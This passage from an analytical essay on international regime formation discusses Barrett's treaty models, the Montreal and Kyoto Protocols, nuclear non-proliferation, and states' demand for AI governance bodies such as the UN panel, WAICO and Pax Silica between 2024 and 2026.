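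The finding is plausible and partly supports both sides. Business demand tends not to produce integration without a leader, as power theorists would expect, but a leader can achieve little if nobody wants a larger market. The finding's weakness is that an "undisputed" leader is hard to recognise before knowing the result, so a researcher may be inclined to see leadership wherever integration worked. West Germany often paid for compromises in the European Community, yet de Gaulle's France fiercely disputed the Community's direction and the Community survived.

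### Why some organisations do more than others

A need may also explain why an organisation exists but not how much authority it has. Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks examined this in *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), using the delegation and pooling scores described earlier, which cover 76 organisations from 1950 to 2010. They also recorded which of 25 policy fields each organisation dealt with.

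They start from two conflicting pressures. Many problems cross borders, which is a reason to include every country affected. But people are more willing to be governed together with those they regard as part of their community. A worldwide body such as the postal union can handle a narrow task because its members can specify in advance what they are agreeing to. An open-ended commitment, such as the Treaty of Rome's promise of an "ever closer union", leaves future obligations unknown, and governments mainly accept it with countries they have a lot in common with.

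The statistical results broadly fit this. Organisations whose members shared more in culture, law and political institutions tended to have open-ended founding contracts, and these organisations added policy fields over time. Organisations with a wider range of policies also tended to delegate more to independent bodies, which can prepare decisions that members would struggle to manage themselves. Majority voting, by contrast, was more acceptable where tasks were narrow and membership was large.

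Functional pressure from shared problems thus appears to help explain large organisations with specific jobs, while community appears to help explain organisations that can take on new jobs without a new treaty. The study is stronger evidence than a handful of case studies, but it measures community by similarities between countries rather than by whether their citizens feel attached to one another. It also covers only existing organisations, 76 in total, so it can compare strong ones with weak ones but provides no evidence about needs that led to no organisation.

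### The spread of nuclear weapons

The non-proliferation regime is difficult to explain with any of the theories discussed so far. In *Explaining the non-proliferation regime*, Smith (1987) called it a serious anomaly and argued that neither power nor "egoistic self-interest" could adequately explain why it formed and lasted. He proposed giving knowledge and learning a central place in the explanation.

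It is easy to construct a self-interested reason for the regime. Suppose that three states are neighbours, and that having the bomb is worth 3 units to a state, while each neighbour's bomb leaves it 2 units worse off. Each state gains 3 by arming, whatever the others do. But if all three arm, each gets 3 − 4 = −1, so each would be better off if none had armed. These states need a treaty and inspectors to check that everyone keeps to it. The regime also offers members help with civilian nuclear technology, which Haggard and Simmons list among the benefits that regimes can withhold from outsiders.

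But states had this need long before the treaty existed. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968. By then five states had tested nuclear weapons, up from one in 1946.

Hegemonic stability theory can explain some of what happened in between. The United States supplied much of the technology and used this to impose conditions. It first inspected foreign reactors under bilateral agreements, then handed the task to the International Atomic Energy Agency once the agency had set up its own procedures. When France tried to buy Canadian uranium without restrictions in 1956 and 1965, the United States objected and both sales fell through, but France still built a bomb. But the treaty was a joint project of two rival superpowers, and exporting countries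 tightened their rules in the 1970s, when French and West German firms were breaking American dominance of the reactor market. If the regime had depended on one dominant supplier, those rules should have loosened.

The timing of American demand supports Smith's emphasis on learning, because ideas about how to use American power changed in the mid-1960s while that power stayed much the same. After China's first test in October 1964, Secretary of State Dean Rusk could still imagine circumstances in which the United States might want India or Japan to have nuclear weapons. In January 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, advised President Johnson to oppose their spread to friends as well as enemies. The United States had also been considering a nuclear force shared with its European allies, which Moscow feared would give West Germany access to the bomb.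 Once Washington dropped that plan, the two governments could agree on a text.

Smith's argument works best against versions of the theories that treat interests as obvious. Kenneth Waltz, an expert on power, argued in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. If he could reach that conclusion, a government's position does not automatically make it want to stop the spread. Keohane can answer that he never claimed to explain why governments want agreements. This answer saves his theory, but it means the theory does not explain the most important change in the story.

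### Necessary, sufficient or neither

One can be very confident that need is not sufficient for states to build an institution. Competition policy is a strong counterexample, since governments and firms have recognised the problem for about a century. In the fur seal and Svalbard cases, the same need failed to produce a regime at first and did so only when other conditions changed. The failed 2019 request for a geoengineering study is also consistent with this. Saying that states did not "really" need a regime until they were ready to pay for it and agree on its terms would save the claim only by including in the definition of need everything that need was supposed to cause.

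Whether states build institutions only when they need them depends on what "need" means. Functional need, meaning a cross-border problem that states cannot solve alone, is not necessary for regimes in general, since states have built human rights courts without it. Somebody almost certainly always expects some benefit from a new regime, whether money, influence or a clear conscience, but that is close to true by definition for anything people do on purpose.

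A narrower claim looks more promising. Governments seem to negotiate binding rules on environmental problems only when they believe the harm crosses borders. Forests, reefs, ozone and acid rain all fit this pattern, but these are only a few cases and one researcher did much of the comparison, so moderate confidence seems right. The belief matters more than the harm, so a serious problem can go without a regime for as long as the evidence of cross-border harm is poor.

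Nobody can yet say how much need raises the chance of a regime. Estimating this would require a list of problems on which states could have cooperated, including those that never reached a conference, and a measure of the need for a regime on each, taken before anyone knew the outcome. Dimitrov and colleagues called for an inventory of this kind in 2007. Problems like Arctic haze would be the hardest to find because they attract few negotiators or scholars.

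## Does a state that wants a regime gain by joining it?

A state that wants a regime may not join it once it exists. The postal union reserves its main benefits for members, so a government that wants an international post has good reason to belong. But a healthy ozone layer benefits every country, including those that didn't pay to protect it, so a state may do best if others sign a treaty and it stays outside. Joining under pressure is the reverse case, in which a state belongs to a regime it never wanted.

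The economist Scott Barrett turned this problem into a theory of treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). When no third party can enforce a treaty, it can last only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

### Four members out of a hundred

Suppose 100 identical states share a problem. A state that contributes to the solution gives up 3.5 units and brings 1 unit to every state, including itself. No state will contribute alone, since it would give up 3.5 units to get 1. If all of them contributed, each would give up 3.5 units and receive 100, a net gain of 96.5.

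Now suppose states can sign a treaty, and its members contribute whenever that makes them better off as a group.

| States contributing | Each contributor nets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 96.5 | No outsiders |

The treaty ends up with four members. If one of them left, the other three would lose 0.5 each by carrying on, so they would stop and everyone would get 0. Each member therefore prefers to stay and net 0.5. But a fifth state would net only 1.5 by joining, compared with the 4 it already gets outside.

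Each of the 96 outsiders gains eight times as much from this treaty as a member does, so they want the regime to continue but do not want to join it. The model does not determine which four states will sign, and every state would rather be an outsider. Even a treaty this small might never form, because each state could wait for others to sign first.

### Little to gain, many members

The four members raise the world's total gain by 386 units, 4 per cent of the 9,650 that full cooperation would bring. If contributing cost more, the treaty would need more members to be worthwhile, and so it would be larger.

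| Cost of contributing | Members | World's gain from the treaty | World's gain if all contributed | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 386 | 9,650 | 4% |
| 20.5 | 21 | 1,670 | 7,950 | 21% |
| 60.5 | 61 | 2,410 | 3,950 | 61% |
| 98.5 | 99 | 149 | 150 | 99% |

The treaty comes close to full cooperation only when full cooperation would achieve very little. Barrett (1994) concluded from two models that when many countries share a resource, treaties can do little to improve on what states would do anyway. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free-riding then takes stiff penalties, and states are reluctant to impose penalties that also hurt themselves.

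In the example, if all 100 states contributed, a state that left would save 3.5 units and lose 1, a net gain of 2.5. To deter it, the others would have to withhold at least 2.5 units of their own contributions. That would leave them about 239 units worse off in total, so they would probably not do it.

A treaty can avoid this difficulty by requiring less. Suppose all 100 states sign but each makes only 4 per cent of a full contribution. A state that leaves then gains only 0.1, and the others can cancel that gain while losing less than 10 units. But the world gains the same 386 units as it did when four members contributed in full. States can therefore still free-ride in a treaty that all of them have signed, because each does too little. Barrett still thinks a "broad but shallow" treaty is better than a "narrow but deep" one for problems such as climate change, where sharing the work more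 widely makes it cheaper.

Almost every state has joined the United Nations climate convention of 1992, which does not require its members to cut emissions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, found only Andorra, the Holy See, Iraq and Somalia outside it, and described compliance as perfect.

Lawyers and political scientists have argued about what such good compliance means. Abram and Antonia Chayes pointed out that states have an excellent record of keeping their treaty promises, and thought penalties unnecessary. George Downs and colleagues suspected that states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. Barrett objects that both sides neglect participation. Since a state can usually withdraw by giving notice, a penalty for breaking the rules does little unless something also deters the state from leaving. Anything that deters it from leaving will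 generally deter smaller breaches as well.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The states in the example either contribute in full or do nothing, but cooperation also falls far short when states can choose how much to contribute. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) uses a standard model in which each further cut in pollution costs more than the last. In this model, only three states sign the treaty, however many states there are, and each signatory cuts three times as much as it would alone. If each of 100 states would cut 1 unit without a treaty, the treaty raises the total from 100 to 106, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 10,000.

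A more important assumption is that states can renegotiate. If they could commit themselves to scrapping the treaty as soon as anyone left, all 100 would sign, because a state would lose 96.5 units by leaving. But if one did leave, the other 99 could still net 95.5 each by carrying on, so they would have good reason to renegotiate and keep the treaty going. Barrett points out that governments do renegotiate, and had already renegotiated the ozone treaty several times. He shows that if states can renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible among three or more of them, even if they are patient and expect to deal with one another indefinitely.

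This is reasonable for governments that only count costs and benefits, but less convincing for those that also want to fit in or be well thought of, as many apparently did when they joined the landmine ban. The model also deals with one problem at a time, although a state that free-rides on one treaty may need its partners' help with something else.

### Making membership worthwhile

The simplest remedy is a benefit that only members receive. In the example, a state ends up 2.5 units worse off if it joins a treaty whose members will carry on regardless, so every state would join if membership brought it some other benefit worth more than that. The economist William Nordhaus proposed something like this for the climate. According to *Earth stewardship*, he suggested that participating countries give one another trade benefits unavailable to the rest. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding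 Club* instead proposes refunds for members, to give states a reason to accept deep commitments, stay in the treaty and comply with it.

Trade restrictions on outsiders work differently because they get stronger as more states apply them. Suppose each member's restrictions reduce every outsider's payoff by 0.05 units and leave the member's own payoff unchanged. With 99 members, the remaining state would get 94.05 outside and 96.5 inside, so it would join. With only four members, an outsider would still stay out. The tipping point is 50 members, above which states prefer to be inside. The restrictions thus turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. According to Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, this is the most that linking trade to a public good can achieve.

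A minimum participation clause can get states past such a tipping point. If the treaty comes into force only after 52 states have ratified it, an early ratifier risks nothing, and once the treaty takes effect it has enough members to make staying worthwhile for each of them. Without trade restrictions the clause is weaker. A treaty that required all 100 states to ratify would in principle make each of them indispensable. But if 99 had ratified, the last state could refuse knowing that the others would be tempted to rewrite the clause.

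Such a clause also gives bargaining power to any state whose ratification is still needed. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out, the others could not reach the emissions threshold without Russia. Barrett reports that Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb before they would ratify. The concession kept them in but reduced what the treaty would achieve.

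A threat to restrict trade is most believable when production would otherwise move to non-members, a problem known as trade leakage. Members then benefit from a trade ban because it protects their own efforts.

Barrett finds that side-payments by themselves hardly change how much cooperation states can sustain. The four members in the example would gain 4 units between them if a fifth state contributed, and it would accept 2.5 to do so. But with five contributors, no single one is essential any more. If an original member left, the other four would still find it worthwhile to carry on, and the leaver would get 4 units without contributing instead of netting less than 1. Side-payments are more useful when states differ, because rich countries with much to gain can pay poor ones that would otherwise have no reason to take part. They also make trade restrictions fairer, since it would be harsh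 to punish a country for not paying to solve a problem that barely affects it.

### When one defector can ruin everything

Some problems have a threshold beyond which disaster follows, such as the stock below which a species of fish dies out. Suppose each of the 100 states would lose 50 units in a disaster, which will strike unless they all give up 3.5 units to prevent it. A state that believes the others will contribute has no reason to free-ride, because it would save 3.5 units and lose 50. This is a stag hunt, so each state needs only assurance that the others will contribute, which a treaty can give.

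Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a game of this kind. Six players each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett attributes this mainly to a rule against communicating, and calculates that a treaty would have solved the problem. Each player would promise €20 and keep €20. If one withdrew, the other five would pay €84 in total, leaving the pot €36 short. The player who withdrew would be no worse off paying the €36 and keeping €4 than paying nothing, since a 10 per cent chance of keeping €40 is also worth €4 on average.

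The solution depends on states knowing where the threshold is. In the example with 100 states, suppose instead that the number of contributions needed to prevent disaster is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. Each contribution now lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. A contribution is worth 0.5 to the state that makes it but costs that state 3.5, so no state contributes, even though each contribution is worth 50 to the world. Barrett finds that uncertainty about where the threshold is normally prevents cooperation, while uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes little difference. The location of the climate threshold is very uncertain, so fear of catastrophe probably won't make states cooperate, even though it is a good reason to.

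### Montreal and Kyoto

The standard comparison is between the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals (1987) and the Kyoto Protocol (1997). Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that their outcomes differed mainly because of what the United States expected to gain. For his American figures, he uses government estimates for Montreal, in 1985 dollars, and estimates by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto, in 1990 dollars.

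| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit to the United States | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Expected cost to the United States | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Net result if the United States acted alone | +$1,352 billion | −$325 billion |
| Net result for the world | About +$900 billion | About −$120 to −$240 billion |
| Who must cut | All members, with more time for poorer ones | Industrialised members only |
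| How long the limits last | Permanently | 2008–12 at first |
| Treatment of outsiders | Ban on trade in the chemicals and products containing them | None |
| Members in the mid-2000s | 183 | Over 130 |

On these figures, the United States had no reason to free-ride on the Montreal Protocol, since it would have gained by making the cuts alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It still wanted a treaty because other countries' cuts would more than double the benefit. Kyoto, by contrast, appeared to leave the United States worse off even if every country complied.

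The best evidence for Sunstein's view is that governments changed sides. On ozone, the United States pressed for deep cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, while Britain, home to a large producer of them, led the resistance in Europe. On climate change, Britain was among the governments keenest to act and the United States was among the most reluctant. A general fondness for environmental treaties cannot explain why each country switched. Party politics cannot explain the American switch either, because Ronald Reagan supported the Montreal Protocol and the Senate objected to Kyoto's terms while Bill Clinton was president.

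The numbers for Kyoto are much less certain than the table suggests. An early analysis by the Clinton administration estimated that Kyoto would add $70 to $110 a year to a family's energy bill by 2010, while an industry-funded study estimated a cost of $2,700 per household. The $12 billion benefit counts only Kyoto's own modest cuts, which Nordhaus and Boyer expected to reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100, and leaves out the benefits of any stronger treaty that might have followed. Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone loss. The number of activities matters apart from the expense, because many more industries and ministries have to agree.

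American interests also do not explain why poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol. Many used little of the chemicals, and Sunstein notes that countries with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to fear from skin cancer. The treaty's design seems more important. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and by July 2007 the fund had received $2.27 billion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money persuaded them, although the trade ban had also recently taken effect and may have influenced them too.

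The members never had to impose the trade ban on a country that refused to join, which Barrett takes as a sign that the threat worked. When Russia risked breaking the rules in the 1990s, the others hinted at restricting its trade, and that worked too. Trade restrictions would be much harder to apply to greenhouse gases, because making almost anything produces them, and customs officials would have to know how each product was made.

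Kyoto's penalty was weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 in the next period, but it could ask for a looser limit in that period or postpone the penalty again. Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, where the injured party imposes the penalty. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit in response to illegal American tariffs on steel, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to take effect.

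The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols both eventually had more than 190 members, but they were not equally successful. Kyoto set no limits for China, India and other developing countries, and Russia's limit was far above its actual emissions, which had collapsed with its economy. Barrett and Sunstein both expected many countries not to comply. The countries that remained bound by their targets met them on paper, as one would expect with a shallow treaty, though several did so by buying permits or credits from abroad. Barrett cites a calculation that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to, because many chemicals that destroy ozone also warm the planet. He suggested in 2008 that a separate treaty modeled on Montreal might control some industrial greenhouse gases better. In 2016 the Montreal members agreed to phase down one group of them, the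 hydrofluorocarbons.

### Pushers and draggers

Barrett's simplest model treats all states as identical, but in practice some want a regime far more than others. In 1994 the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed that a state's position depends on how vulnerable it is to damage from pollution and how much it would cost to reduce that pollution.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
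|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost** | Dragger | Intermediate |

Pushers are expected to demand the strictest rules and draggers the weakest, with the others in between. A state's position in the grid can change. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after learning how badly its forests were damaged. A cheap substitute for a chemical can turn a dragger into a bystander.

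Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, report that the grid's predictions about ozone largely came true. One exception was the United States, which the grid classed as an intermediate although it led the campaign for deep cuts. On acid rain in Europe, the grid explained the pushers well, but most states in the other three groups were passive.

Ian Rowlands later applied the grid to climate change. He predicted whether each of 24 countries would promote an agreement, resist it or remain passive, and 11 behaved as predicted. Random guessing would get about eight right, so this is weak support for the grid. The poor fit may be because vulnerability and cost were both hard to measure for climate change in the early 1990s. Yasuko Kawashima interviewed people in five rich countries and found that Americans stressed the cost of cutting emissions, as the grid would suggest, but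 that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless of cost.

The grid predicts what rules a state will ask for, but not necessarily whether it will join. A vulnerable state with low costs may want strict rules and still gain by leaving the work to others. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect some of these states to cut pollution even without signing, because they benefit from their own cuts. This is plausible for acid rain that falls close to its source, but less so for carbon dioxide, because a small country receives almost none of the benefit of its own cuts.

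### Who ratifies

Roberts, Parks and Vásquez (2004) looked for both the deeper social causes and the immediate political causes of ratification, using 22 environmental treaties and 192 countries. They found that ecological vulnerability did not help to explain ratification, although it should if vulnerability and cost determined membership. Countries dependent on a narrow range of exports ratified fewer treaties, partly because such countries tend to have weaker institutions and civil society. Some governments may therefore stay out of treaties because they lack the capacity to take part, not because they have calculated that free-riding benefits them.

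Counts of this kind give every ratification the same weight, although some commit a state to much more than others. China's ratification of Kyoto committed it to no cuts, while Japan's committed it to a target that it was missing by 13 percentage points in 2005. The factors that predict ratification in general may therefore predict poorly which states will accept a burdensome limit.

Comparing states that did face limits avoids some of this problem. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change* compares the United States and Australia, which had not ratified Kyoto, with Canada, Japan, Russia and the European Union, which had. It considers electoral incentives, policymakers' moral commitments and political institutions. Cost is consistent with Russia's decision, since Russia stood to earn money by selling spare permits, but not with Canada's or Australia's. According to Barrett's figures, Canada's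 emissions were 31 percentage points above its target by 2005, compared with 23 for the United States. Australia was within its limit when changes in land use are counted, but it did not ratify until December 2007.

Institutions probably explain part of the difference between Canada and the United States. A Canadian cabinet can ratify a treaty without the kind of Senate majority that an American president needs. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, did little to meet its target, and withdrew in 2012 before anyone could hold it to account.

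## What states have sought from AI governance so far

Canada's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol showed little about how much it would give up for a stable climate, and signatures on AI agreements call for the same caution. Governments' proposals, refusals and spending are better evidence of their demand, as is whether the agreements they signed require anything of them.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) gave two reasons why AI was becoming a subject for international rules. First, AI creates externalities across borders. A country with loose rules may gain an edge, for example in autonomous weapons, and push others to loosen theirs. Second, multinational firms develop AI in several countries at once, so no single government can regulate the whole process.

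Tallberg and colleagues proposed explaining AI rules with theories of power, interests and ideas, which scholars had already applied to trade and the environment. Researchers using theories of power would focus on rivalry between the United States, China and the European Union. Those using theories of interests would study which governments would gain from cooperating, and those using theories of ideas would study where shared ethical principles came from. Tallberg and colleagues offered this as a research agenda and did not test the theories against one another.

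At the time there were many AI governance initiatives but very little law. A Council of Europe inventory listed 166 initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 by national authorities. Tallberg and colleagues described the result as a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body above them.

The regime complex still has no centre, but it has changed. In 2024, the EU adopted a binding AI Act and the Council of Europe opened a binding convention for signature. Governments, which had mostly issued principles, have begun to found standing organisations. They also recognised a new externality at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

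Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important collaborations. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Many governments therefore had a reason to want a forum that included them, whatever they thought of AI's dangers.

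### From consensus to a vote at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's main decisions on AI show how quickly the American position changed.

| Date | Decision | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution on safe AI for sustainable development | Adopted by consensus | Led it |
| July 2024 | Resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | Adopted by consensus | Co-sponsored it, with China leading |
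| August 2025 | Resolution A/RES/79/325, on a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote | Did not force a vote |
| November 2025 | Committee vote on autonomous weapons | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions | Against |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Against |

Resolution A/RES/79/325 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise research every year without prescribing policies. Governments and others discuss AI governance at the dialogue, which the resolution scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can oblige a state to do anything.

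The panel responds to a functional demand for information of the kind Haas described, since most governments cannot assess frontier AI themselves. The Dialogue responds to a more normative demand by hearing from all 193 UN members, most of which did not belong to the earlier clubs.

In the vote on the panel's members, 117 countries were in favour and only the United States and Paraguay were against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Because 72 UN member states did not vote, the result is better evidence that few governments objected than that most were enthusiastic.

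American opposition had grown over the previous year. President Biden's government signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, but President Trump's government declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026 the United States and more than 80 other countries endorsed a non-binding declaration at a summit in New Delhi, but Kratsios repeated that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

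The American position shifted between 2024 and 2026 after a change of government, as Moravcsik's emphasis on domestic politics would lead us to expect. AI had not become less risky, and American power had changed little. A theory that treats American interests as fixed could explain either the 2024 sponsorship or the 2026 vote, but would struggle to explain both.

### China's organisation

On 26 July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign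 Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

The original 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), bringing the total to 37. By November China was reporting 38 founding members. The extra member may be a later signatory, or China itself if the original 29 did not include the host.

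China was also the first to ratify, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026). The spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the Global South. The other signatories have yet to show what they will contribute.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. WAICO's objectives include widening access to AI and promoting safe and ethical systems. None of this obviously limits what a member may build. Two days after the signing, Hárs noted in the commentary *WAICO emerges* (2026) that the agreement's text was not yet public, so outsiders could not check its rules on admission,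 voting or money.

Hárs also notes that the United States, every EU member, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India stayed away in July. He suggests that Ethiopia and Kenya, which owe China for large infrastructure projects, had little choice but to sign. He offers no direct evidence of pressure, and most African countries did not sign, including some that also borrow from China. Still, the possibility illustrates Gruber's argument that joining does not prove demand.

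Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan for WAICO with 14 other AI instruments and institutions. They scored each from 0 to 1 for its emphasis on seven themes, and combined five of the scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Emphasis on development (0–2) | Who may join |
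|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 2 | Any state |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 2 | States in the region |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 2 | Any state |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 2 | Any state |
| OECD AI principles | −1.0 | 0 | States with enough capability |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0 | States that share its values |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0 | EU members |

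Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combined open membership, no test of values and an agenda centred on development. However, the index is tilted because it adds three themes and subtracts two, so a body that gave all five full emphasis would score +1, not 0. The researchers also took WAICO's aims from a founding statement but those of several rivals from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be narrower. The tilt does not affect the development scores. Six of the eight Western-led bodies in the full comparison score 0 on development and none scores 2, although the difference in documents may exaggerate the contrast. China seems to have found a demand that those bodies had largely left unmet.

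Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO as "competitive regime creation", Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's term for building a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. On this reading, China's demand for WAICO is strategic, but its partners may want other things, for example cheap AI or a more equal say.

### The supply-chain pact

The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and equipment that AI requires. The signatories of its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, call a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to their economic security. By June 2026 the group had 21 members, counting the EU as one, and 35 countries had signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)).

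In November 2026 some of the members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, counts nine, leaving out Singapore. Jacob Helberg, an American official, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

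In a declaration on AI security, the United States and nine other countries promised to better protect AI technologies that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage if it obtained them illicitly. They also agreed to identify critical infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026)).

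Pax Silica mostly reflects strategic demand. The aims stated at a Hudson Institute event on the pact with Helberg included making American-led systems "the global default". The pact also reflects functional demand, because the know-how, machines and ports behind a single chip may be in different countries, and none of them can protect the whole chain alone. The American government rejects AI governance through the UN, where it has one vote in 193, but the pact shows that it still organises international cooperation on AI where it can choose its partners.

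That contrast leaves some doubt about the government's motive. It may object to a forum that it doesn't control, or it may object to regulating AI in any forum, since the San Francisco Declaration does not limit what its signatories may develop. The government's response to an offer of binding safety rules within Pax Silica would help show which explanation is right, but nobody appears to have made such an offer.

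Some countries have joined both groups. Kazakhstan was listed as a Pax Silica member in June 2026, and three weeks later its minister for AI signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. A state that does this probably wants chips and investment from Pax Silica, and technology and a voice from WAICO, so its membership in either is weak evidence that it shares the founder's aims.

### A forum, a benefit or a constraint

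Governments have been asking for three different things, so adding up these signatures doesn't show that demand for AI governance is strong. Some want a forum where they can learn and be heard. Some want a benefit, such as computing power, training or secure supplies of chips. Others want a constraint, a rule against doing something dangerous.

| Agreement or vote | What states mainly sought | Main kinds of demand |
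|---|---|---|
| Capacity resolution, 2024 | Benefit | Functional and normative, and strategic for China |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Forum | Functional and normative |
| WAICO | Forum and benefit | Strategic for China, functional and normative for many others |
| San Francisco Declaration | Benefit, and a constraint on outsiders' access | Strategic, partly functional |
| Council of Europe convention | Constraint on members | Normative |
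| Autonomous weapons vote | Eventual constraint on everyone | Functional and normative |

The sorting is a matter of judgement, because governments rarely have a single motive and seldom reveal their real motives. The last column is less certain than the middle one, which is based mainly on the texts' provisions.

A forum requires the least from states of the three. It needs a room, a secretariat and some experts, and governments can ignore discussions they dislike. Providers of a benefit must spend money or give up a technological lead. A constraint limits each member's freedom of action and achieves little unless the most capable states accept it. The number of states willing to sign should therefore fall from forums to benefits to constraints, except where a constraint applies mainly to others.

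The vote on autonomous weapons, which 156 states supported, is the nearest thing to worldwide demand for a constraint. But most of those states have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up, and the five opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, which have or are developing them. Natorski notes that agreement on the subject has been difficult to reach within the UN's convention on conventional weapons. This resembles the case of tactical nuclear weapons, where the states that wanted limits could not supply them.

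### Who would gain from limits on frontier AI

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's grid predicts a state's position from how vulnerable the state is to a problem and how much addressing it would cost the state. Nobody has measured either for frontier AI, so every entry in the table below is a judgement. The table is based on a hypothetical treaty that would limit how states and companies develop the most capable models.

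| | Vulnerability, as the government appears to see it | Cost of limits | Predicted role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Disputed at home, low to judge by its UN votes | Very high | Dragger |
| China | Moderate | High | Between dragger and intermediate |
| EU | High | Moderate | Pusher, if costs stay moderate |
| Middle powers | Varies | Low to high, depending on their industry | Mixed |
| Poorer states | Low, though actual vulnerability may be high | Low directly, perhaps higher indirectly | Bystander, or pusher if they come to feel vulnerable |

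The cost entries for the United States and China are the most reliable, because the strongest AI developers are in those countries. The vulnerability entries are much less reliable. Even if its industry stays the same, a government may change its role when it learns of a danger, as West Germany did over acid rain.

The EU has behaved like a pusher, passing binding rules of its own. It has fewer leading AI companies to protect than the United States, so limits do it less economic harm. That may be why it passed the rules, but a commitment to fundamental rights would lead to the same policy.

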